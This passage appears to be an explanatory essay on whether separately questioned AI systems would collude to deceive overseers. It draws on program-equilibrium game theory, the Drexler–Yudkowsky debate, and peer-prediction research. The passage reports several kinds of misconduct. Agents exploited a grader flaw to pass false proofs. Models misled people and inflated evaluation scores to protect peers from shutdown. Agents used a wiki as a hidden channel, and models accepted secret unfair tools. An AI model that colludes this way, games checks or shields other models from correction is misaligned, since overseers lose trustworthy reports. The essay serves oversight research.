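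All of these programs need accurate access to the other party's code. Each party must also be committed to the program it shows, because a proof about B's program is useless to A if B can then act on a different one. Comparing texts is quick, but searching for proofs may take impossibly long. Barasz and colleagues say that FairBot still works with a limit on proof length if the limit is high enough, but they regard both the perfect exchange of code and the long computations as artificial.

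### Running the other program instead

It may be impossible to prove anything useful about a very complicated program. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) showed how a program can return to the simpler plan of running its opponent's program. A small fraction of the time, it stays silent without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program with itself as the other player and copies the opponent's choice.

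Suppose the fraction is 10 per cent and both A and B use this program. A's program will usually run B's, which will usually run A's, and so on. But each run has a one in ten chance of staying silent without running the other program, so the chain ends after an average of nine simulations. The last program stays silent and each earlier one copies that answer, so A and B both stay silent. If B switches to a program that always confesses, A's program will confess 90 per cent of the time, and B's expected sentence will rise from one year to four and a half.

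With three parties, this method may never finish, because each program has to simulate two others and each simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve the problem by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence determines the number of layers of simulation, and each layer receives a shorter version of it, so the process has to stop.

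With a shared sequence of random numbers, their programs can sustain almost everything that Tennenholtz's theorem allows. Cooper and colleagues also prove that no simulation-based programs of this kind can do so without one. A questioner would therefore have a reason to keep shared random numbers from the parties, even though the numbers contain no information about the crime or what anyone has said.

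### Exact copies

Suppose A and B are exact copies who have received the same information and offers. Few parties are this similar. For AI systems built on language models, Kundu and colleagues say this similarity would require the same underlying model and the same instructions, among other things.

Such copies will give the same answer even when questioned separately, unless they choose at random, so the second answer adds no evidence to the first. Separation does prevent them from taking different roles. Two copies might both gain if one confessed, the other stayed silent, and they shared the benefits, but neither can tell which role is its own.

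The questioner can still get copies to confess by making a double confession better for both than mutual silence, for instance by offering each a six-month sentence if both confess. Copies would then confess whether they reason evidentially or causally, but innocent copies would confess too.

Giving the copies different information can separate them more effectively than putting them in different rooms. Suppose an officer may have told B that A has already confessed, and that B would believe this and confess. A has been told nothing like this. If A stays silent, B will too, unless the officer has spoken to B. Let *t* be the probability that the officer has. A then expects 1 + 9*t* years for staying silent and five for confessing, so even an evidential reasoner should confess if *t* is above 4/9. The officer doesn't have to say anything to A, as long as A thinks it likely enough that B has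 heard something different.

Differences that don't affect the decision are less useful. Howard treats a program's stored data as part of the program, so two copies of MIRROR with different memories would no longer recognise each other. But he adds that the programs could compare only the part that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma. The copies would then match despite their different memories, as long as that part never uses those memories.

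If the questioner wants facts instead of confessions, different information has another advantage. Two copies who saw the lorry from different places can give answers worth comparing, and separate rooms stop them from pooling what they saw. But they may still follow the same rule for answering. If one copy decides it is safest to say the headlights were on, the other will probably decide the same, whatever each of them saw.

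### Similar reasoners

Separation achieves more when the two people merely think alike. It stops them from agreeing on a story or exchanging promises, and leaves each to estimate how similar the other is. The questioner can make that harder by not revealing who the other party is or what offer they have received. Reducing the sentence for a double confession from five years to two also helps, because the evidential reasoner then stays silent only if *q* is above 10/11 (91 per cent).

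But questioning suspects in separate rooms can also help keep them silent. Once A knows what B did, A's own choice is no longer evidence about B's. An evidential reasoner who learns B's choice should therefore confess, whatever B did. Only a suspect who doesn't know the other's choice has an evidential reason to stay silent. This fits Shafir and Tversky's finding that players stayed silent most often when they did not know the other's move, although they explained it differently. None of this means the questioner should pass answers on, because some people stay silent when they learn that the other person did.

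### Strangers who can inspect each other

Two parties who can read each other's programs can both stay silent even if they reason differently. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), a FairBot that searches for proofs and one that runs simulations will both stay silent when paired. Questioning the parties in separate rooms does not prevent this if they exchanged programs beforehand, because neither needs to hear from the other again.

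The questioner has to keep each party from knowing how the other will decide. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both parties can change what they do without the other detecting it, the only stable outcomes in which neither randomises are those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that leaves mutual confession. Mutual silence is not stable because A could replace its silent program with one that looks the same to B but confesses. B's program would still stay silent, so A would go free instead of serving a year. In their simulations of populations of programs, mutual silence became more common when the programs had more information about each other.

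People cannot hand over the text of their minds, and Barasz and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to humans. A gang might come closest by testing its members, for example by staging an arrest and seeing who talks. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a party can behave well in such a test and differently elsewhere. A staged arrest would therefore protect the gang only if its members could not tell it from a real one.

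## Putting several AI systems to the same question

A developer may want to know whether a long program contains a hidden flaw, or whether an AI system's proposed plan is dangerous. If people cannot check the answer, and the developer does not trust any single system to answer honestly, one option is to ask several systems and try to stop them from coordinating to deceive people.

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, made the case for this in a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and restated it in 2025 in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He thinks that whether superintelligent systems (ones far more capable than people) would collude depends on how people set them up. He was answering the view that they would inevitably collude, which would make it pointless to use some of them to check the others.

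### Drexler's six conditions

Drexler lists six features of a group that make collusion easier or harder:

| | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|---|
| **Number** | There are few systems | There are many |
| **Sensitivity to defectors** | Some of the systems can succeed without the rest | A single honest system can ruin it |
| **Diversity** | The systems have similar histories and aims | Their histories differ and some have opposing aims |
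| **Communication** | Any system can send information to any other | Information flows only through a few channels |
| **Repetition** | They choose repeatedly and see each other's actions | They choose once and see little |
| **Shared knowledge** | They all know that these conditions hold | They lack shared knowledge of their situation |

The right-hand column resembles the interrogation story, in which the suspects sit in separate rooms and choose only once. But a developer has more control than the police, who have to question whoever was involved in the crime. The developer can decide how many systems to ask, what each one knows, and whether to have some of them find fault with the others' answers.

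Drexler adds that developers have practical reasons to meet most of these conditions anyway. Several different systems are likely to propose better answers than one, and separate critics catch more mistakes. If the developer uses fixed models, which do not learn from one question to the next, each answer is in effect a one-off choice. Each system needs only the information for its own task, so it may know little about the other systems.

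The first two conditions must both hold. One of Drexler's readers pointed out that dictators keep their inner circles small because a plotter can more easily find enough allies in a large one. Suppose a plot needs ten members and each person is 50 per cent likely to join. The chance of finding enough plotters is 0.1 per cent in a circle of ten and 59 per cent in a circle of twenty. Adding systems therefore helps the questioner only if a few honest ones can spoil the deception.

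Drexler claims only that some arrangements would prevent collusion, so he does not count the failure of other arrangements as an objection. A critic replied that developers have to choose between approaches and need to know how likely each is to work. The critic thought that copies of one system were fairly likely to collude, and that communication between systems operating over the internet would be hard to restrict. Language models also learn from much of the same text, so they have a lot of knowledge in common.

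Drexler agreed that copies call for caution. He suggested that developers sometimes treat several copies as a single source of information. They could also rerun a copy from a saved state to see what it would have done in different circumstances.

### Why Yudkowsky expects collusion

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, replied to Drexler. He thinks it would be arrogant to expect a questioner's arrangements to stop twenty much cleverer systems from deceiving people together if all of them would do better that way than by informing on each other.

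He suggested that the systems might manage this if each simulated a range of other systems it might be dealing with, and joined the deception if enough of them seemed likely to do the same. This resembles superrationality and requires no messages between the systems. People could not join such a bargain because they could not predict the systems' choices well enough.

Yudkowsky and Drexler disagree partly about what honest answers would be good for. Yudkowsky conceded that some possible groups of twenty systems would inform on each other, and that weaker systems might fail to collude. But he doubted that weaker systems could help protect people from the stronger ones that would follow a few months later. Drexler thought they could, by helping people design and test defences in advance.

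Drexler and Yudkowsky also disagree about the burden of proof. Drexler said that dismissing a promising approach required something like a theorem, and Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to produce one. Yudkowsky's argument shows that the systems would have a motive to collude, but not that they would succeed. The elders who accused Susanna had a strong motive to name the same tree and failed to do so. However, staying silent about a danger takes much less coordination than inventing matching details, because silence is a focal answer.

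Another argument for expecting collusion doesn't require the systems to simulate each other. Powerful parties who dislike each other often unite against a weaker one, as rival colonial powers did against the people whose land they wanted. They can do this because they negotiate with each other faster and more precisely than the weaker party can negotiate with either. This makes communication between the systems especially important, and Drexler would restrict it, among other things.

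One researcher takes a position in between, arguing that carefully designed large groups could make collusion very unlikely. But in an unrestricted contest between two systems, such as a debate in which each tries to persuade a judge, the researcher expects collusion to become almost certain as the systems become more capable.

### One truthful system among twenty

Another participant in the exchange with Yudkowsky described the situation as a Prisoner's Dilemma. People would stop using any system they caught deceiving them, which for the system would amount to death. If even one of twenty systems told the truth, people would shut down all those that had kept silent.

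To see whether this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose staying in use is worth 1 to a system that tells the truth, and being shut down is worth 0. If all twenty stay silent, the deception succeeds and is worth *G* to each. Let *q* be the probability that the other nineteen all stay silent. A system gets 1 for telling the truth and expects *qG* for staying silent, so silence is better when *q* is greater than 1/*G*.

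If *G* is more than 1, this is a coordination game. Each system does best by staying silent if all the others do, and by telling the truth if any other does. The questioner would have to promise a lone informer more than *G* to turn the game into a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Preventing AI systems from coordinating their answers may be impossible if they stand to gain a great deal. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, published on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares such oversight to a few children trying to govern a city of sociopaths. The children use a chest of treasure to reward any sociopath who informs on a plot, but this works only until the sociopaths are strong enough to take the chest.

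The website adds that systems with aims unlike ours would have the most to lose if they helped people build a superintelligence that shared human aims. They might never get another chance to take control, so they would look especially hard for ways to collude just before the work was finished.

High enough stakes can make silence worthwhile even when there are many systems. Suppose each system thinks that each of the others is 95 per cent likely to stay silent, independently of the rest. With nineteen others, *q* is 38 per cent, so silence is worthwhile if *G* is more than about 2.7. If *G* is 1,000, silence is worthwhile with up to 134 others.

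This assumes that each system understands its situation. A participant in the discussion suggested giving each system only the question, so that it could not tell a real case from a training exercise in which developers would correct a wrong answer. A superintelligent system might infer that other such systems exist. Drexler argues that it should then also infer that some of them are quite different from it and might be judges or competitors, which would make collusion risky.

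### How closely the systems' choices match

Suppose each of twenty systems stays silent about a danger 95 per cent of the time. If they choose independently, all of them stay silent 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). If their choices always match, all of them stay silent 95 per cent of the time. The chance that nobody speaks therefore depends on how many separate choices the group is really making:

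| Independent choices | Example | Chance that nobody speaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Twenty copies that always match | 95% |
| 2 | Ten copies of each of two systems | 90% |
| 4 | Five copies of each of four systems | 81% |
| 20 | Twenty unrelated systems | 36% |
| 90 | Ninety unrelated systems | 1% |

These figures partly support the view that large, varied groups are safer than two-party contests. Even if two systems choose independently, there is only a 10 per cent chance that either will speak.

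But diversity matters much less if each system is nearly certain to stay silent. If each stays silent with 99.9 per cent probability instead of 95, twenty independent systems all stay silent 98 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky expects something like this from very capable systems with a lot to gain. The dispute is therefore partly about how correlated the systems' choices are and partly about how strongly each system would prefer silence.

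The questioner also has to recognise the truthful answer. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of danger, and each of 20 systems independently gives a warning 5 per cent of the time when the danger is real. If each also gives a false warning 5 per cent of the time, the questioner will hear at least one warning 64 per cent of the time whether or not the danger is real, and will learn nothing from it. If each gives a false warning only 0.1 per cent of the time, hearing at least one warning raises the probability of danger to 78 per cent. A reward for informing could make false warnings more common, as it can with human informants, unless the informer has to provide evidence that people can check.

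### What models do when told they are alike

Kundu and colleagues tested nine language models in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0 to 100 per cent, and collected ten choices at each level. When they did not mention similarity, eight of the models confessed almost every time, while GPT-4o, the oldest, chose more or less at random.

Six of the nine models always confessed at zero per cent similarity and always stayed silent at 100. They began staying silent every time somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. The other three were GPT-4o; GPT-5.4 mini, which confessed at every level; and Claude Haiku 4.5, which stayed silent 70 per cent of the time at 80 per cent similarity but never at 100.

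The models' written reasoning suggests that they mostly stayed silent for their own benefit. Concern for the other player's payoff was rare. Superrational arguments became more common as the similarity score rose, appearing in up to 96 per cent of the reasoning. Some models treated the score as the probability that the other player would match their choice. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whom it could not influence.

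This is a problem for a questioner who relies on the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the models had exchanged no promises or messages. They also gave too much weight to poor evidence. Some stayed silent even when the researchers said the similarity score came from coin tosses or dice rolls. Three sometimes stayed silent when they knew only that a score existed but was unavailable.

Models that read each other's reasoning tended to overestimate how alike they were. On a very hard exam, where their answers often differed, pairs of models gained only about 2 per cent of what they could have gained from mutual silence when the similarity score was based on how often their answers agreed. They gained 62 per cent when they judged similarity themselves after reading each other's answers and reasoning.

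Other results are more encouraging for the questioner. Some models stayed silent less often when the researchers described the score as a measure of difference instead of similarity. Silence based on similarity was also much harder to achieve in a related game with more than two players, which supports Drexler's condition about numbers. But the models played only for points, and none had any facts to reveal or hide.

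### Coordinating without an agreement

The evidence so far is mixed on whether more capable systems coordinate better. If they always did, Yudkowsky's argument would become stronger with each new model. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tested pairs of models on games played without a prior agreement. More capable models did not reliably do better, and neither did models with more time to reason. Extra reasoning made some models more likely to invent a convention and assume their partner would follow it.

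Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, similarly reports that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence) work well together when one can treat another as a tool, but have more trouble treating each other as peers with their own goals. These failures do not show that models would be bad at staying silent together, since that requires no elaborate convention.

Models can also affect each other without deliberate coordination. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents had access to a shared memory, but nobody told them it was shared. What some agents stored there changed what others did. The effect depended on the instructions. When given no general description of how to work, three-quarters of the agents using GPT-6 Astra never stored their own intermediate results after finding the memory empty. The study did not establish that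 any of the agents intended to coordinate. Even so, a developer who wants independent answers may need to separate the systems' files as well as their conversations.

It can be hard to find every channel in advance. In *Import AI 472*, an issue of a newsletter about AI research, Clark describes how agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki. The agents were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it, yet they used the wiki to share answers and help each other with their task.

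Repetition can in theory help the parties to cooperate, but it does not always do so. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how much history models could see while playing several social dilemmas. In one set of results, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated with the other player 87 per cent of the time with no history, 99 per cent with a history length of one and 25 per cent with a length of eighty. Gemma-3-12B cooperated almost every time, however much it saw. These models chose without reasoning first, which made some of the results unstable. A questioner who hides the past from models may therefore not make them less cooperative with each other.

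### Whether AI systems report each other

The most detailed evidence comes from a Google DeepMind experiment, *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. According to Clark, the researchers gave 71 mathematics problems to 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They told the agents not to cheat and warned them that the system would detect false proofs and give no credit for them. The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read each other's successful solutions in a shared library.

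After almost an hour, the group had correctly solved 37 problems. One agent then found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through the library, and within 27 minutes the group had submitted false proofs of the other 34 problems.

The researchers divided the agents into four groups:

| Group | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Used the trick | 9% |
| Hesitated, then used it | 5% |
| Objected to the cheating or reported it | 24% |
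| Did not notice it | 62% |

Some of the agents that objected wrote to the organisers or warned the others, and one stopped working on proofs until the organisers dealt with the problem. None of this stopped the cheating, because nobody was monitoring the reports and the agents had no power to remove a false proof.

In the experiment, agents using the same model made different choices in a shared situation. Of the 38 that took a side, 24 objected and 14 cheated. The agents had discovered different things at different times, and some of those that cheated had repeatedly lost problems to other cheaters. The choices of systems built on the same model are therefore not always as closely correlated as those of the exact copies in the calculation above.

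It is weaker evidence that rewards would make AI systems inform on each other. The agents that reported cheating had not been promised a reward, and the cheaters had not agreed to keep a secret. At least one objector also suspected that the exercise was a test of its behaviour, and an agent that objects for that reason might not object elsewhere.

In the staged cases of misconduct in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, model families also differed widely in how often they told outsiders without being asked. This supports asking systems from several developers. But if one family reports far more often than the others, the questioner needs to know how often its reports are false.

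In some experiments, models protected each other instead of informing on each other. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that every model tested sometimes misled people or took other harmful actions to protect another model from shutdown, although nobody had told it to. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that these actions included inflating the scores of models they were supposed to assess. A questioner who asks one system to grade another therefore cannot assume that the grades are unbiased.

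Models may also accept an offer to collude against other players. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered twelve models secret tools that would give them an unfair advantage in two games. Ten accepted both tools at least 98 per cent of the time, even when told that the tools were unfair to others. Accepting an offer is easier than finding a partner and arranging the collusion, so these results do not show that the models would have colluded on their own.

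### What a reward means to an AI system

A prosecutor can safely assume that most suspects want to stay out of prison, but it is harder to know what an AI system wants, or whether it wants anything. In most game experiments, the payoff is a number in the instructions, and the model tries to increase it because it was told to. We learn little from this about what the same model would give up to protect another system, or to pursue an aim that nobody gave it.

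Even simple payoffs do not always predict what models do. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), some models withheld help from other agents even though they would have lost nothing by helping. The researchers examined 8,807 passages of private reasoning from 45 runs and found explicit plans to withhold information or use it for bargaining. They acknowledge that such reasoning may justify a choice after the fact instead of causing it, but the patterns were consistent across runs.

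Unlike a promise to a suspect, a reward in training can change a system's behaviour even if the system does not want the reward or know about it. The training process uses the reward to adjust the system so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. A developer could therefore train systems to inform on each other without offering them anything they value.

The same behaviour can come from different aims. A system that tells the truth throughout its training may have learned to be honest, or it may have learned to say whatever earns approval. The developer cannot tell which from its rewards, because both kinds of system would have earned the same rewards.

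### Honest answers and expected answers

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove two results about this problem. They consider a developer who wants an AI system to report its beliefs, including beliefs about facts the developer cannot observe. An evaluator, which may be a person or another mechanism, rewards the answers it judges to be true.

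Suppose an engineer uses 1,000 examples to train a system to judge whether code contains mistakes. The engineer overlooks one kind of mistake and labels 50 faulty examples as correct. An honest system that notices every mistake scores 950 points, while a system that predicts the engineer's labels scores 1,000. This illustrates the first result, that if an evaluator makes mistakes a system can learn to predict, the most capable system under that training gives the answers the evaluator expects.

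Now suppose the engineer labels all 1,000 examples correctly. Both systems earn 1,000 points, so the training does not favor the honest one. They differ only later, when they examine code with mistakes too subtle for the engineer to notice. The honest system reports the mistakes, and the other says what the engineer would say. The second result is that such training may produce either system, even though every reward was correct.

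The theorem covers methods that choose between systems only by how well they perform in training, so it might not apply to a method that also examined how a system works internally. It also does not prove that training will always produce the dishonest system. Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and the developer describe the world using the same set of variables, which may not be true of a very advanced system.

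Asking twenty systems does not solve the problem if their developers trained them in similar ways. All twenty might have learned to give the answer that people expect. They would then agree without colluding, and a reward for exposing a liar would make no difference, because every system would be following the same rule.

### Peer prediction with language models

Peer prediction does not depend on an evaluator's opinion of each answer. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. Their method works as follows:

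1. Several models answer the same question and explain their reasoning.
2. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer, which is the target.
3. The expert reads another model's answer, which is the source, and estimates the probability of the target again.
4. The source earns the logarithm of the second probability divided by the first.
5. The process repeats with each model as source and as target, and with any other experts.

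The expert does not have to decide which answer is right. The idea is that a good answer helps the expert predict the others, including wrong ones. Someone who can solve a hard problem can often guess where other people will go wrong.

In the earlier example of the lorry, honest witnesses agree 68 per cent of the time. An expert whose predictions reflect this rate would give a source log(0.68/0.50) = 0.31 when the answers match and log(0.32/0.50) = −0.45 when they differ, so honest witnesses would average 0.07. If both witnesses always said yes, and the expert learned to predict this, neither answer could improve its prediction of the other and both would score zero. But an expert that still predicted honest answers would give each witness 0.31 every time.

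Qiu and colleagues prove that if the models and the experts start with the same beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any party a higher score. They also prove an approximate version for parties whose beliefs differ, provided there are enough parties. With four possible answers and fairly similar beliefs, the formula can require about 720 participants and 720 experts for a 95 per cent chance that nobody can gain more than 0.1 points by lying. The training experiment used four participants and one expert, so this theorem does not guarantee that experiment's result.

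### Training and evaluating models this way

For the main test, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions in 85 domains, including mathematics, law, medicine and general knowledge. They had the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy afterwards. The participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). One copy had instructions to deceive. The expert was SmolLM-135M, a model about sixty times smaller.

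The researchers made a model less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, teaching it to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than asking a model to judge the answers directly, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

The researchers then tested whether the scores could identify deceptive answers without any further training. Direct judgment did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times larger than the judge. Peer prediction worked well even when the deceptive models were more than 100 times larger than the expert, and it generally became more reliable as the size gap widened.

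Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A capable juror can work out much of the case alone, so an informant's evidence makes little difference, but a weaker juror has to rely on the informant. An honest informant then helps a lot and a deceptive one does a lot of damage, so the scores differ more when the expert is weak.

A further experiment measured how closely the scores matched the correctness of individual answers. The participants ranged from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and a correlation of zero would mean that the scores were no guide:

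| Size of expert or judge, in parameters | Peer prediction | Direct judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, answers with higher peer prediction scores were less likely to be correct. A questioner with a strong and trusted judge would do better to ask it directly. Peer prediction is more useful when no such judge exists, and the questioner can first try several experts on questions with known answers.

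All of these correlations are low, partly because each answer is either right or wrong. When the researchers averaged scores and accuracy by subject, the correlation was 0.50. It was 0.80 for mathematics, 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. The scores could therefore badly mislead a questioner in some subjects.

In most of these experiments, the researchers had told some models to deceive. They also tested a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback, and again found that weaker experts did better. The results were similar when the participants came from different model families, or when half of them were deceptive. This is some evidence that the method does more than favour answers that resemble the majority's.

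### When half or more of the models deceive

The theorems cover a party that lies while the others stay honest, but not collusion. In an appendix, Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four models with one, two or three deceivers. When the expert was Mistral-7B, which was almost as large as the participants, a single deceiver scored lower than the honest models. But when half or more of the group were deceptive, the deceivers scored higher, so training on those scores would have rewarded deception.

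A much smaller expert, SmolLM-360M, did better. It still favoured honest answers when two of the four models were deceptive, but gave mixed results with three. The researchers also tested what would happen if one model changed its answer while the others kept theirs. On average, honesty earned more than deception with one, two or three deceivers, so the scoring usually gave a model an incentive to be honest even when most of the others were not.

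Each deceiver in these groups followed its own instructions without agreeing with the others on what to say, so the groups were not really colluding. Deceivers who settled on the same false answer would be easier to predict from one another and could score higher. Qiu and colleagues call protection against collusion an open problem. They suggest looking for guarantees like those in distributed computing, where a network can keep working correctly as long as not too many of its members are faulty or dishonest.
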